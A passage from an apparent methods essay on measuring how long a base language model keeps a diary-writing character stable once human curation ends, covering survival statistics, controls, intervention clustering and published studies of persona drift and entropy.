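For this reason, 20 continuations from each of five checkpoints would be more informative than 100 from one. Reporting the share of surviving continuations that drift at each step also helps. This share stays at 20% if p is the same everywhere, but falls in the mixed case because the weaker texts drift early and the steadier ones remain.

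### What longer or shorter survival would mean

Suppose that half of the continuations are still in character after eight segments, which corresponds to an acceptance probability of about 0.92 per segment for character alone. The simplest explanation is that the curator had also been rejecting segments for other reasons, such as dull prose, and that the model was more stable than the curation rate suggested. The raters may also be more lenient than the curator. Or the good entries may have made the keeper's character more stable, so that p was higher at the checkpoint than its session average.

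It would be more puzzling if only one segment survived. If the curator simply took the first acceptable branch, the earlier equation ties the two results closely together, so a large gap between them needs a specific explanation. The checkpoint may have come just before a hard moment, such as the shipwreck, or the raters may have noticed a slow change that the curator missed.

The curator may also have steered the text away from bad segments before they appeared. Someone who often passes over an acceptable branch because it seems to be leading towards a ghost story keeps the next segment likely to be acceptable. The rejection rate then looks low because the curator is good at avoiding trouble, and the text deteriorates quickly once curation stops. In this case, a lower rejection rate would go with less stability.

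Recovery needs to be reported separately from survival. Two models might both have a median survival of three segments, but one model's keeper might mention a radio and then return to 1890, while the other's becomes a museum editor and stays one. Someone who only wanted the diary to end well would have to give the second model much more attention.

### Controls

To find out how much the curated opening contributes, a program could also build diaries by choosing a branch at random at every step. These would be ordinary rollouts, made with the same software and segment lengths. At p = 0.8, only one in 87 would get through 20 segments without a failure, but about a third would get through five, so an earlier checkpoint is more practical. If the curated diaries last much longer after release than the random ones that are still acceptable at the checkpoint, the curator's choices have made the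 text steadier in ways that the acceptance standard doesn't capture. Real diary entries of the same length would be another useful comparison, since they contain none of the model's mistakes.

Several curators should each use every model, without knowing which is which and in random order to spread the effects of practice evenly. Lee and colleagues' study shows why one curator isn't enough. It measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of each session writers spent interacting with GPT-3 rather than writing alone. One writer averaged about 0.75 and another less than 0.2. Some writers worked more closely with GPT-3 when its suggestions were more random, and others when they were less random. A change of temperature could therefore look like an improvement to one curator and a decline to another.

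*Plan, Write, and Revise* (2019) compared a story-writing system working alone with versions in which people could change only the storyline, change only the story, or take turns with the system. In some experiments, the researchers asked people to improve only creativity, relevance, or coherence of cause and time. A study of curation could do the same by asking one group to protect only the keeper's character and another to make the diary enjoyable. The difference between their rejection rates would show how much of the work went into style.

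A fixed automatic scorer removes differences between people and doesn't get tired, although it may score one model's style higher and can miss things that readers notice. One way to summarise its results, shown in *SPASM*, is to plot the drift at each turn and report the area under the curve. If two keepers end up equally far from where they started, the one who changed earlier has the larger area.

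What a character says about himself is not enough to show that he has stayed the same. The keeper might call himself a man of few words but talk at length. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models with personas that had different levels of ADHD symptoms, in 1,370 conversations of 18 turns. The characters' descriptions of themselves stayed very stable, but observers saw the traits less and less in their behavior. These models were following persona instructions, so the result doesn't show how a base model's keeper would change, but it does show that self-descriptions and observers' judgments can disagree.

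Curators and raters should record drift separately from dull prose. In the example with a 36% acceptance rate, 1,000 draws would include 100 character breaks and 540 segments that were in character but dull. A log with only "accept" and "reject" would combine these into 640 rejections. With separate codes, readers could calculate that 90% of segments stayed in character, as long as the curator also checked dull segments for drift.

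Early endings need a separate code from drift. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested base models by giving them examples of the task and found that they sometimes stopped early or refused to write. They did worse than their instruction-trained versions when the target was 8,192 words. If the keeper's diary ends after two segments, counting it as drift would make the model look unstable, and leaving it out would hide a real problem. Researchers can instead report that the keeper lasted at least two segments and give the share of continuations that ended early.

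### When interventions happen, and what they are for

An average intervention frequency also doesn't show where the interventions occur. Suppose two curators each make ten interventions in a diary of 10,000 tokens. One makes a small change every 1,000 tokens, while the other makes all ten in the entry about the night of the shipwreck. Both average one per 1,000 tokens, but the model wrote thousands of consecutive tokens of the second diary without help.

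A simple test for clustering is to divide the diary into 1,000-token stretches, count the interventions in each, and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. The ratio is about 1 when interventions are scattered at random, 0 for the perfectly regular curator, and 9 for the one who made all ten in a single stretch.

If the curator's contributions cluster at scene changes, the model may be keeping a character consistent within a scene but not when the setting or company changes. The curator may equally have plans for those scenes. Janus describes adjusting the form and frequency of contributions to suit the situation, so a cluster may have little to do with the model's errors.

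The type of intervention helps to separate these explanations. Typing "Tender came at noon" steers the plot, while changing "Radioed" to "Signalled" repairs a slip. If most of the changes around the shipwreck are repairs, the model probably handles that part poorly. A reminder that Tom has drowned restores a fact that may no longer be in the model's prompt. If such reminders begin about sixty entries after his death, when the record of it drops out of a 6,000-character prompt, the prompt limit is the likely cause, and a different base model with the same limit might do no better.

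Releasing the diary at different points is also useful. If the keeper usually persists for ten segments from the middle of a quiet week but only two from the evening before the wreck, a single median would not describe either case.

When writers use suggestions can reflect the writer as much as the model. *Ink and Algorithm* divided Lee and colleagues' sessions into one-minute periods and sorted the sessions into four groups by how people used GPT-3 over time. In one group, writers asked for most of their suggestions in the first half, apparently to get ideas, and then worked more independently. In another, they asked more often in the second half but became less willing to accept the suggestions. A third group used suggestions at a steady rate. The groups' average acceptance rates ranged from 62% to 77%, although all the writers used GPT-3.

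The steady group changed only 17% of the suggestions they accepted, compared with 34% to 46% in the other groups. They were also the least satisfied with their finished texts, and they gave the highest average score, 3.56 out of 7, to the statement that they would have written something better alone. A low editing rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the suggestions suited the writers, since some people may leave a text unedited because they don't care enough to fix it.

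### What experiments have found so far

A search for published work turned up no direct test of whether base models that need less curation are more stable. Users have compared models informally by how many samples they had to read to find a good one, but no study seems to have compared base models' curation rates under a common standard, or to have curated a long text, released it and measured how long a character lasts. Akoury and colleagues used the closest method, comparing two sampling settings by how much of the text people kept. They did this partly because the stories were too long for paid raters to judge reliably, and raters in a release test would have the same problem.

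The studies of uncurated base-model text mostly measure signals inside the model. Cao and colleagues found that entropy rises as base models continue a story. Larger models predicted human text better, but their entropy grew at about the same rate as that of smaller ones. This is the best reason to doubt that fewer rejections mean a more stable model, because a larger model might write a better next segment without staying stable any longer on its own. Applying this to characters is still a guess, because entropy doesn't measure whether the narrator has changed.

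They also prove that a program could in principle stop the rise without making the model worse at predicting human text. The program would lower the probability of tokens that lead to very uncertain continuations, much as a curator avoids a branch that seems likely to go badly. The method is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every possible token at every step.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) seems to show the opposite. It reports that longer outputs from base models often have lower entropy per token because the later text becomes redundant. The results may conflict because Cao and colleagues averaged the entropy at each step across thousands of samples, while the newer result concerns how entropy varies with the length of the output. A text stuck in a loop can run for a long time with very low entropy. The keeper could become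 either incoherent or endlessly repetitive, and an average over many diaries might hide one of these failures.

Marwah and colleagues tried to combine several warning signs in one score. They studied nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, including base and instruction-trained versions, and defined a Fatigue Index at each step t as

FI_t = 0.40 A_t + 0.35 E_t + 0.25 D_t

A measures how much attention to the prompt has faded, E how far the entropy is from a healthy range, and D how far the model's internal state has moved from where it was at the end of the prompt. Each is scaled from 0 to 1. The index correlated with repetition at 0.94. It also distinguished degraded from undegraded task performance with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

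These results are strong, but the index could easily mislead someone using it to monitor a story. The index already includes entropy, which repetition usually lowers, so some of the correlation is expected. A good diary should also move away from its opening entries as new things happen to its keeper, and the index would count some of that movement as fatigue. The comparison between kinds of model is a useful warning against general claims, because instruction-trained models deteriorated faster than base models below 3 billion parameters but more slowly at 7 billion.

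Nearly all experiments that follow characters over long texts use models with further training rather than base models. *ContextEcho* found that neither a chat model's family nor its level of reasoning was enough to predict how far its assistant persona would drift in long coding sessions. Replacing the history with a shorter summary didn't reliably restore the persona. In *Point of Order*, training models on the speakers' own deliberations made the simulated speakers steadier than prompting alone did. Between early and late turns, a program's accuracy at identifying the speaker changed by an average of 0.080 with training, compared with 0.128 with prompting alone, and training helped in 12 of 18 comparisons.

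Such results should not be applied to the keeper, because a base model has had no chat training. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites work by Lu and colleagues that found a direction in chat models' internal activity, the "Assistant Axis", along which the models drift during long conversations. It also describes an argument that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most. Chat training gives a model one assistant to move away from or return to. Without that training, a base model's keeper may drift towards a museum catalogue in one rollout and a ghost story in the next, and the speed at which an assistant loses its manner is a poor guide to either.
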